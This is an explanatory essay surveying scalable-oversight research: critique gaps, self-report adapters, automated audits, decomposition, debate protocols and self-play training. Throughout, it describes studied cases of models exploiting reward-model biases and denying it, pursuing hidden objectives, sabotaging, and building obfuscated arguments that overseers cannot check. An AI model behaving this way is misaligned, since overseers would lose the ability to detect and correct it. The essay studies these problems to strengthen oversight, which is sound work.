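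A model may be able to tell that an answer is poor without being able to say what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers to the same question and comparing two ways of choosing between them. The first was to keep the answer that the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw. The second was to have the model criticise both answers and keep the one whose critique people judged less severe. If choosing by rating produces better answers than choosing by critique, some of what the model has detected is missing from its critiques.

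Suppose that 50% of a model's summaries are good, and that choosing by critique raises this to 55% and choosing by rating raises it to 60%. The five-point difference between critique and rating is the gap between articulating flaws and detecting them. In the real experiment, the gap for summaries was positive and stayed about the same size as models grew, so the results don't show that scale will close it. The gap was also positive for a logic task, but it was negative for addition and reading comprehension, where critiques picked out better answers than ratings did.

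A positive gap may not mean that the model is withholding an insight. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary has a flaw, without having found one. An overseer could still reject the answer or get a second opinion because of the rating, but wouldn't learn what to ask about. They acknowledge that their approach doesn't help when a model can't put a problem into words, and that this may be a core difficulty of alignment.

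Later research is mixed on how well critics keep up. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a study of oversight through arguments between models, cites experiments with four oversight games in which oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests the kind of judgement that automated research would need. Models see two versions of a machine-learning experiment, one with a planted flaw, and choose the sounder one. Frontier models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended partly on which version came first. The researchers call these results optimistic because a real proposal may have several interacting weaknesses and has no corrected version to compare it with.

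Misleading critiques can also do harm. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, they sometimes led a stronger model to give worse answers than it did without a critique.

### When a narrow question hides the answer

A model sometimes fails to report a problem that it would have reported if the overseer had asked a broader question. People do this too. In a well-known experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) looked for the same effect in language models.

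Shin wrote 64 radiology cases that each mentioned a lung nodule and a more urgent finding, such as a life-threatening collapsed lung. When asked to report all significant findings, four models mentioned the urgent finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent finding in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. When asked to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned the urgent finding in any case.

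In the last result, the models were only following instructions. The middle result is more troubling, because a doctor who asks for a detailed work-up of a nodule hasn't told the model to leave out a collapsed lung. However, the cases came from templates rather than hospital records, some of the models are old, and one flagship model in the wider study usually reported the danger anyway.

In a test on 24 cases, a separate critic model with an open-ended instruction restored every finding that the first model had left out. Overseers could therefore, with little extra effort, follow any narrow question with a broad one, preferably to a fresh model. But any competent reader of these cases would see that a collapsed lung matters. A second model is less likely to help when a finding's importance depends on an idea that neither model has.

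### Models that report on themselves

A critic can judge only the answer, but the model that wrote it may have information about why it wrote it that way. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Split Personality Training*, using a model that other researchers had trained to exploit made-up biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. One of these biases favoured answers that mention countries' populations in brackets. Because the biases were made up, an outside reader would have no particular reason to suspect them.

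Dietz and colleagues trained a small add-on, called an adapter, that is switched on only after the model has answered, so that the model reviews its own answer as a second, honest persona. The best version flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and correctly passed 95.3% of those that did not. An ordinary copy of the underlying model, reading the same answers as an outside reviewer, flagged only 46.1% of the exploiting answers. The model with the adapter often named the bias in its written review. A version trained without examples of reward exploitation did about as well.

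However, the training examples had to be cases where the researchers could reliably tell that the model had misbehaved and was aware of it. The method therefore doesn't obviously extend to harm that the model doesn't recognise as harm.

OpenAI has trained models to write confessions, which are separate reports that follow the main answer. Dietz and colleagues say that the reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task, and that the confessions left out little of the misconduct. A confession could reveal a shortcut that an overseer had no reason to suspect.

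Other methods still need someone to ask the model a question. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave it long tasks with a goal they told it to keep secret. For example, it had to book conference flights only with American Airlines, even though this was far more expensive. When they asked directly about hidden objectives, its answers scored 0.98 for identifying them, on a scale where 1 means no misses or false alarms. Without the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0.

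The model revealed the most when the interrogation began with a multiple-choice question. Starting with open-ended questions led to more denials. Questions about harm also worked less well, partly because overpaying for flights isn't obviously harmful. An overseer who asked only whether the model had done anything harmful could therefore miss a secret goal that a direct question would have revealed.

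Anthropic's introspection adapters are meant to let an overseer uncover a model's habits by asking general questions. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, most of them to have a single known habit, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained one adapter that works on all the copies. With the adapter attached, a copy describes its own habit when asked a general question, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics. The researchers hoped that the adapter would also work on new models with habits absent from its training.

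The adapter was tested on *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as opposition to AI regulation. The models are built not to reveal these behaviours when asked. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, a modest improvement on 53% with the next-best tool.

A harder test used a model with 52 biases like the ones in Dietz and colleagues' experiment. In response to 100 general questions, it disclosed 16 of the biases with the adapter and 2 without. But it never disclosed their common purpose, which was to get high scores from its reward model. An overseer would have received a list of odd habits and would still have had to think to ask what they were for.

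The adapter also produces many false reports, often attributing the habits it was trained on to models that don't have them. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model with no planted behaviour that produced a detailed and sinister confession, whose specifics mostly followed from the question. An overseer who asks leading questions may therefore get answers that repeat their own suspicions.

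False reports are less of a problem when the overseer can check them. If a model reports that it downplays fire risks, a tester can ask it about fire safety a hundred times and read the answers. Even if the report turns out to be false, it has given the overseer a good question. But a report about a motive, or about behaviour that appears only in rare situations, may be almost as hard to check as the original work.

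### Models that write tests for other models

Developers can also have models write the tests. In 2022 Anthropic used language models to generate more than 150 evaluations of other language models, and some of these evaluations uncovered behaviours researchers hadn't seen before. Those evaluations were collections of written questions, while newer tools produce situations that unfold as the tested model responds.

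The best known of these is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A person writes a short instruction, called a seed, that describes what to investigate. An auditor model then plays the user and invents tools for the tested model, along with the results those tools return. It can also go back and try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript. In a first trial with 111 seeds and 14 frontier models, Petri drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with human misuse.

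The auditor invents the details, but people mostly decide what the test is about. They also decide what counts as a bad result. Petri comes with 38 scoring scales, including one for how funny the model is. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) kept only the 8 scales that both concerned misalignment and showed a difference between models. It also kept only 101 of the 173 seeds in its version of Petri. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives the auditor a bit more freedom by telling it to invent a new scenario instead of reusing a familiar template, but the instruction still names the failure that the scenario should bring out.

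In March 2026 Anthropic described "abstractive red-teaming", which searches for whole categories of user requests that reliably make a model act out of character. The search could find a category that no tester would have guessed. It describes the category in ordinary language, so people can understand the result, though someone still has to define what acting out of character means.

Automated audits can catch serious problems when the model isn't hiding them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a person and an auditing agent five models to examine. The person and the agent identified the three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, and five models is a small sample.

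An audit may also find few problems because the auditor wasn't good enough. *ANCHOR* (2026) compared Petri with an auditor trained to test agents that carry out real actions on a computer. Claude Haiku 4.5's harm-and-risk score, where higher is worse, was 13.0 under Petri and 82.1 under the other auditor.

Shared blind spots are a particular worry when one model does several jobs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. If the model doesn't regard a behaviour as a problem, it is unlikely to create a situation that tests for that behaviour, and may score it well if it appears by accident. One precaution is to use models from different companies. According to notes published as *Petri*, tests of Claude Mythos Preview used auditors from Anthropic and OpenAI, and judges from those companies and Google. This should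 help with quirks from one company's training, but probably less with gaps in the human writing that all these models learned from.

Realism is another difficulty, because a model that notices it is being tested may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to make its scenarios more convincing. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each audit from a record of a real, harmless coding session. This may also help with blind spots, since real sessions contain messy details that neither a person nor a model would invent. But if one of those details leads the model to cause a kind of harm nobody has named, the judge's instructions won't cover it, and the transcript could easily get a good score.

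## Can models break a problem into questions people can answer?

An overseer can often ask a question that is too big to answer, such as whether a new AI system is safe to release. Decomposition means splitting such a question into smaller ones and combining their answers to answer the original. People may be able to answer the smaller questions, and if a model does the splitting, it may include some the overseer would not have thought to ask.

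### Who writes the smaller questions

In iterated amplification, a person breaks the problem into questions for a model to answer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. The person asks several copies of the model which design would be more useful, which would cost less, and what could go wrong with each, then weighs their answers and picks a design. The developers then train the model to predict the decision the person reached with the copies' help. The improved model can answer harder subquestions, so a person working with copies of it can make better decisions, and the cycle repeats.

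To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person writes subquestions and combines answers. Christiano and colleagues also thought that a very sophisticated model might eventually write useful subquestions itself. But in their experiments, a hand-written program split up five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model trained this way learned almost as fast as one trained on true answers. The program needed to supply only 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per problem, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues warn that these results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

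Recursive reward modelling splits up the evaluation of finished work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper, which a user has to rate. The user decides what needs checking, such as whether the experiments were sound and the result is new, and assigns these checks to agents already trained on simpler tasks. The user combines their reports into a rating, and the ratings train the reward model for the paper-writing agent.

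The list of checks has to be exhaustive, because the agent may do anything with an aspect of the work that nobody rates. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another point out what is missing. They leave open whether small mistakes by the checking agents would lead to larger mistakes by the agents they help to train.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two agents to argue in short statements before a person, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the recursive form of debate, one agent splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true, and the other picks one to challenge. They then split that subclaim, and continue until the disagreement is small enough for the person to judge. That judgment decides the whole debate, so nobody has to combine a long list of answers.

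*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes two models arguing over a large change to a program. One model, the critic, claims that a function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to one step that calls a software library, and then to whether the documentation matches the version of the library in use. The person only has to look up the version number, and doesn't need to understand the program or think of asking about the library.

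If a circuit of size s can answer a question, the judge in theory needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of the debate, according to *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). For a circuit with a million gates, that is about 23 bits, or roughly three typed characters. This assumes that the debaters argue as well as possible and the judge makes no mistakes.

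### Deciding which research to fund

Suppose a foundation can afford to support one of five research directions. One would produce better tests for dishonesty in AI models, and another would produce tools that read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. The director, who isn't a specialist, asks a model which direction to fund. The example is invented, but it follows the pattern of the transit plan. The model might begin with these questions about each direction:

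- What could we do that we can't do now if the work succeeded?
- How likely is it to succeed?
- Would somebody else pay for it anyway?
- Could anyone misuse the results?

The model then splits each of these further. For the honesty tests, the chance of success might depend on whether a pilot study worked, then on whether a second team got the same result, and finally on whether that team's tests caught 14 of the 20 dishonest models they examined. The director can answer the last question by checking a spreadsheet. The decomposition can also raise questions the director may not have considered, such as whether somebody else would pay.

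Other branches don't get much easier when they are broken down. The first question soon leads to how much a test that works on today's models would tell us about far more capable ones, which nobody can look up. Somebody also has to combine the answers, which might involve deciding whether a one-in-ten chance of a breakthrough is worth more than a modest result that is almost certain. Christiano and colleagues hoped that models would learn value judgements like this from the way people combine answers. Here the model would learn from a director who isn't a specialist.

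The director also supplied the top question. If the best use of the money is a sixth direction, no amount of detail about the other five will reveal it. Asking "Which research should we fund?" would leave room for a sixth, but the director would still be assuming that the money should go to research.

One approach is to make "What should we ask?" the top question, since anyone can ask that. A model could split it into smaller questions: which decisions the foundation faces this year, what facts could change each decision, and which of those facts nobody has checked. This might lead to a question whose importance the director might see at once, such as whether all five directions would become useless if future models stopped reasoning in readable text.

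The director now has to recognise a good question instead of thinking of one. That is a big improvement if people can recognise good questions they couldn't have thought of. But nobody can look up whether a list contains the ten most important questions. A critic like the one Leike and colleagues suggest could name a missing question, and the director might agree that it belongs on the list. If the critic finds nothing to add, the list may be complete, or the critic may have missed the same questions as the model that wrote it.

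### A book cut into passages

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried decomposition on summarising whole novels, a task that takes people many hours. A simple program cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the book. At each level, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two, and the model trained on their choices. People who judged the higher levels read the summaries from the level below instead of the book. Having them read the book would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

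For about 5% of books, the result was as good as a human summary. Many of the others left out important details or missed the wider context. The best human summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* describes his upbringing, his marriage and his time in the Senate, while the best one from the fully trained model starts when he wins the presidency. If a lower-level summary drops a detail, a person who reads only the summaries may not know that anything is missing.

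Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It also avoided the hard part of decomposition, because every subquestion was a request to summarise some text, and a fixed rule chose the text. Wu and colleagues left open how many natural tasks people can decompose. Five years later, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that which tasks can be usefully decomposed is still an open question, and warns that decomposition goes wrong when subtasks are vague or lose their context.

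### People and models as judges

Debate began with even less evidence. *AI safety via debate* reported only a basic experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, and debate in ordinary language was still a proposal. Researchers have since run many such debates, with mixed results.

The most encouraging recent result comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single copy argued for a statement the researchers had assigned to it.

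Guessing would give 50%, so these judges were still wrong quite often. But their task was harder because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate helps people answer questions it doesn't cover. Some participants read a debate about one aspect of a topic, then answered a question about another. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. An overseer who settles one question by debate therefore can't count on being better able to answer related questions that nobody raised.

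Weaker models were less reliable judges than this might suggest. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* may help explain such differences. In its experiments, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic commented on the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points with three of the five pairs of models, and made no difference with the other two.

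The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said instead of summarising it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit beyond the first criticism. This is convenient for developers, but it gives little support to the theory of debate, which relies on long chains of ever smaller questions.

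Debate may also be useful for training models. Carro and colleagues credit recent work with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how it is scored. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate training with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces the human rater.

A judge can also side with the better speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add jargon, logical fallacies or length, or to put more emphasis on information that the reader had seen early on. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side accused the culprit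 or an innocent suspect. Ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one model's verdict.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Debates between people revealed a different problem. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, and that they had no fix for this.

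Suppose a debater argues that 8,051 is prime by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that each range contains no factors. The opponent can win by choosing the range that contains 83. But if the number has many hundreds of digits, a quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, and finding them may be impossible in practice. Both debaters then know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which. Each time the opponent picks a range, the dishonest debater splits it into ten more, so the opponent will almost certainly end up challenging a true claim.

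The subquestions here are all clear, but the opponent loses because nobody can tell which one to ask. So a model could split a problem into answerable questions and still leave an overseer no better off, even if a second model is trying hard to help.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, found protocols in which an honest debater can succeed with a manageable amount of computation. But the debaters must write out the entire argument in steps that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

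In prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, the prover still divides the claim into subclaims, but the opponent, called the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until a person can judge what is left. The prover gets a larger reward for exposing a larger error in the estimates.

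In the example of the large number, the estimator can answer that one of the ten ranges contains a factor and give each range a 10% chance of being the one. The prover can't find the factor either, so will probably pick a range without one. The estimator gave that range a 90% chance of containing no factor, so its estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the factor again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. A dishonest prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that nobody can find.

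Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computing power. For an honest prover to be sure of winning, two further assumptions must hold. The prover has to know the right answer to every subquestion it uses, and its argument must be stable. Stability limits how much small errors in the answers can affect the conclusion:

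chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one answer is wrong, and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to wrong answers. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether most of them do, ρ is 4. If each study then has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. For an argument with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, and even a 1% chance of error in each step leaves no guarantee about the conclusion.

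The protocol rejects arguments that are too sensitive, including true ones, because it can't tell the true ones from the false ones. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but the protocol could rule out a superhuman system's best ideas if they depend on long and delicate reasoning. The theory also treats the person's final judgement as correct. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in its main theorem, which three of the current authors found and fixed.

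*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), by some of the same researchers, simplifies the protocol. The opponent either picks a subclaim to challenge or shows that the whole argument is too sensitive, in which case the first debater loses. Suppose a debater claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when most don't. At least 17 of the 66 claims must be false, so checking one at random has about a one-in-four chance of exposing the debater, and ten random checks would miss every false claim only about 5% of the time. If the debater claims that 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, there may be just one false claim. The opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so the rules let the opponent instead object that the argument is too sensitive.

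Unlike the earlier guarantee, which held only on average, this one holds for every question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it relies only on human judgements, with no information about how people make them. But both sides have to agree at the start on how the answers determine the conclusion, for instance by going with the majority of papers. In the funding example, nobody has such a rule for combining usefulness, cost and risk.

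### Learning from verdicts

These proofs show that honest debaters can win, but not that training would produce debaters who know how. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) studies this problem. In its model, questions arrive one at a time. One debater proposes an answer, the two argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides, and they never see the true answer. The researchers count how often the proposed answer is wrong.

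In some of these problems, debaters learn the right answers after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate, but never learn them if they try to beat each other. A cooperative opponent still raises objections, but chooses ones that will lead the judge to the right conclusion. This is surprising because the usual argument for debate is that competition gives each side a reason to expose the other's errors.

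A few wrong verdicts can also cause many more mistakes. Lechner and colleagues describe problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge gets k verdicts wrong. If d is 10, five wrong verdicts could lead to about 50 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labels, the share of mistakes can eventually fall to about the share of wrong labels, but here it may stay several times higher. These are worst cases, and typical problems may produce far fewer mistakes. Still, they make it harder to dismiss results like those of Liu and colleagues, in which rhetoric changed only a minority of verdicts.

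### Small questions that stay hard

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people will always be able to answer the smallest questions a problem is broken into. For example, estimating whether a new model is scheming might require judging how relevant a particular experiment is. The experiment may have used a much weaker model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, and experts may disagree about what it implies for the new one. A mistake about its relevance can undermine every assessment that relies on it, even if the experiment was sound.

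They conclude that decomposition still helps as long as people find each subquestion easier to judge than the original question, even if some subquestions remain fuzzy. It is an open question whether this is true of alignment research, and by their earlier argument about undetected errors, people may not notice if it isn't.

Some tasks are hard to split because they need several kinds of expertise at once. For example, a patient's symptoms might fit diseases from four branches of medicine, and there may be no single specialist who can make the diagnosis. But a cardiologist may be able to confidently rule out heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such judgements in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* to estimate how often an AI system is right, without anyone having to know the right answers.

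Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's answer is the right one. Most of the time it isn't, so they learn only that one option is wrong. They then count how often the AI system avoids the options that specialists have ruled out, and call this share q. The estimate of the system's accuracy is:

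accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the excluded option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The system is wrong on the other 30% of questions, but each wrong answer has only a one-in-three chance of being the option the specialist excluded, so only 10% of its answers are caught. An exclusion contains less information than a full answer, and at this level of accuracy it takes about 3.9 exclusions to estimate accuracy as precisely as one question with a known answer.

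Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to guide the automatic design of AI agents, and performance improved. The method suits overseers who each understand a small part of a problem, but somebody has to list the options first, and the right one must be among them. It wouldn't help the foundation's director much, because a statistician might find a mistake in one of the five proposals but couldn't tell from the statistics alone that another use of the money would be better.

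### Ten findings or one

People can answer every subquestion correctly and still go wrong when they combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes ten research papers, each giving some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails.

A developer could badly misjudge a risk even if every finding is true, by treating findings as independent when they restate the same evidence. Suppose the developer starts with even odds that the next model isn't scheming, and each of ten findings would, on its own, double the odds in favour. If the findings are independent, the final odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves less than a 0.1% chance that the model is scheming. If all ten restate the same evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance is one in three. If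 they fall into three independent groups, each restating one piece of evidence, the odds are 8 to 1 and the chance is one in nine.

Blind spots shared by agents and reviewers can link findings in this way, and so can methods used in several projects. Some of these links are easy to spot, but others may appear only across larger groups of papers, where no two seem connected. A link can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

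Experiments with AI judges suggest that models' mistakes can be closely correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between errors within juries of models, where 1 means that the jurors always make the same mistakes. Juries made up of one Qwen3 model scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on one benchmark. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge. These jurors all voted on the same answers, so findings from separate experiments should be less alike, but ten opinions from similar models may still be little more informative than one.

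Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight protocols don't deal with this satisfactorily. Prover-estimator debate partly does, because the estimator can treat several subclaims as likely to be true or false together, and the stability formula accounts for linked errors. But the estimator has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims, and twenty subclaims have more than a million combinations. The protocol also settles yes-or-no questions, whereas a developer needs to know the probability that the next model is scheming.

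If an agent chose a few key papers for people to combine, people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having the agent run a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the first agent would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. People would then have fewer results to check and combine. However, if the original papers share a mistaken assumption, the first agent could score well with studies that reproduce it.

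Safety engineers can also draw the links between pieces of evidence as a network, like the Bayes nets in the vault example, but only if they know about the links. An overseer could ask a model which assumptions all ten papers share, but a model with the same training as the agents that wrote the papers may miss those assumptions too.

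## What happens when models write their own training problems?

Decomposition and debate both start from a question somebody has already asked. In proposer-solver self-play, a model acting as proposer invents problems, and a model acting as solver attempts them. Training rewards the solver for right answers and the proposer for problems at the edge of the solver's ability. If this kept working as models grew more capable, their practice would no longer be limited to problems people can think of.

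The method comes from games. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. A language model that writes its own problems has no such rules, so its developers need another way to decide which problems are worth solving and which answers are right.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents self-play as an alternative to weak-to-strong supervision. The learner generates its own tasks, and a program checks the answers in place of a weaker teacher. The overseer no longer has to pose problems or judge answers, but someone would still have to tell whether a problem was worth solving.

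### Rewarding problems at the edge of ability

A solver learns little from a problem it always gets right. It also learns little from one it never gets right, because training has no successful attempt to reinforce. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the solver attempt each problem several times, and they base the proposer's reward on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

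Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a reward that is highest when the solver succeeds half the time:

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

Repetitive questions incur a penalty. If 20 of the 100 questions in a batch have very similar wording, each of the 20 loses 0.2.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, adapt the *Absolute Zero* reward to software bugs. Their proposer gets 1 − 1.8s for a bug that the solver sometimes fixes, −0.8 for one that it always or never fixes, and −1 for a bug that fails basic checks. Leaving out the repetition penalty, the three rewards compare as follows:

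| Solver's success rate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Wei and colleagues | −0.8 | 0.55 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

A proposer can't control difficulty precisely enough to benefit from writing almost impossible problems, even though the rewards in the top and bottom rows seem to favour them. If the solver has a 1% chance of fixing a bug and gets eight attempts, there is a 92% chance that all eight fail and the proposer is penalised. Wei and colleagues calculate that their proposer does best by aiming for a solver success rate of around 20%.

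In *R-Zero*, p is the share of the solver's ten answers that match the most common one. It isn't really a success rate, because nobody knows the right answers. It can't be 0, since even ten different answers give a p of 0.1 and a reward of 0.2.

### When a program knows the answer

In *Absolute Zero*, a single model both writes and solves the problems, each of which involves a short Python program, an input and an output. For example, if the program doubles a number and adds one, the input might be 3 and the output 7. The solver sees part of this and has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

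For the first two kinds of problem, the proposer writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The answer key is therefore right no matter how poorly the model understands its own program. The system discards programs that crash, use restricted packages, or give different outputs when run twice. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

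They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on human-written benchmarks. Its average rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks. The mean of these two averages rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. The 3-billion-parameter version gained 5.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version 13.2. Mathematics improved more than coding, even though the model had practised only on programs.

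This doesn't show that the model learned to write good problems. In a separate test with the general version of the 7B model, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, and the final score fell only from 46.8 to 45.4. Most of the benefit seems to have come from practising on whatever checkable puzzles the model could already write when asked. The score fell more, to 43.8, when they instead stopped showing the proposer earlier puzzles that its new ones were supposed to differ from.

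The researchers also tried asking the model for programs that build on earlier ones, hoping the puzzles would become steadily harder. But the model often wrote a new program that only called an old one and returned its result. Extra rewards for variety made no significant difference.

### When the solver votes on the answer

Huang and colleagues wanted a method that would work without a program to check the answers. They train one copy of a model to write mathematics problems and another copy to solve them. The solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The solver trains only on problems where three to seven of the ten answers agree, and it gets a reward for each answer that matches the label.

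Over three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 42.57 to 49.93 on seven mathematics benchmarks and from 26.34 to 31.15 on three general reasoning benchmarks. The paper's abstract reports gains of 6.49 and 7.54 points, which don't match these detailed results. Training on problems with human labels gave a mathematics average of about 50.6, only slightly higher than training on the self-made problems.

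Training the proposer mattered more here than in *Absolute Zero*, at least for the smaller model. Problems from an untrained proposer raised the 4B model's score only to 45.01. For the 8B model, training the proposer added just 1.6 points.

A vote measures agreement, so it can reward wrong answers. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15, but six of the ten answers are 12, three are 15 and one is 20. Training then reinforces the six wrong answers and gives no reward for the three right ones. The proposer's reward has a similar flaw. A badly worded question with two reasonable readings might split the answers evenly and earn the maximum reward of 1, as a good hard question would. Huang and colleagues exclude problems with very little agreement, partly because these are often ambiguous, but a problem with an even split passes their filter.

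In a sample of 200 problems from each round, with GPT-4o's answers treated as the truth, the labels were 79% accurate after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. The problems also got harder. The solver from the first round scored 59% on that round's problems and 47% on those from the third. So the vote became less reliable as the proposer wrote harder problems. This is the usual difficulty of supervising work beyond the supervisor's ability, except that here the model is supervising itself.

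Performance eventually collapsed at every model size. The smallest model, at 0.6B parameters, peaked after one round, while the 4B model improved for three rounds and then got sharply worse. Inaccurate labels don't fully explain the collapse. In another check, the 0.6B model began to decline while its labels were still 71% accurate, but the 4B model kept improving until its labels were only 49% accurate. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also reduces variety and amplifies its biases. When they used one model for both roles, its labels were less accurate from the start and its performance fell after the first round. They suggest that such a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

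### Breaking software in order to repair it

Wei and colleagues criticise self-play that starts from almost nothing. They argue that a person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python but wouldn't learn what real software contains. Their own system starts with real code repositories.

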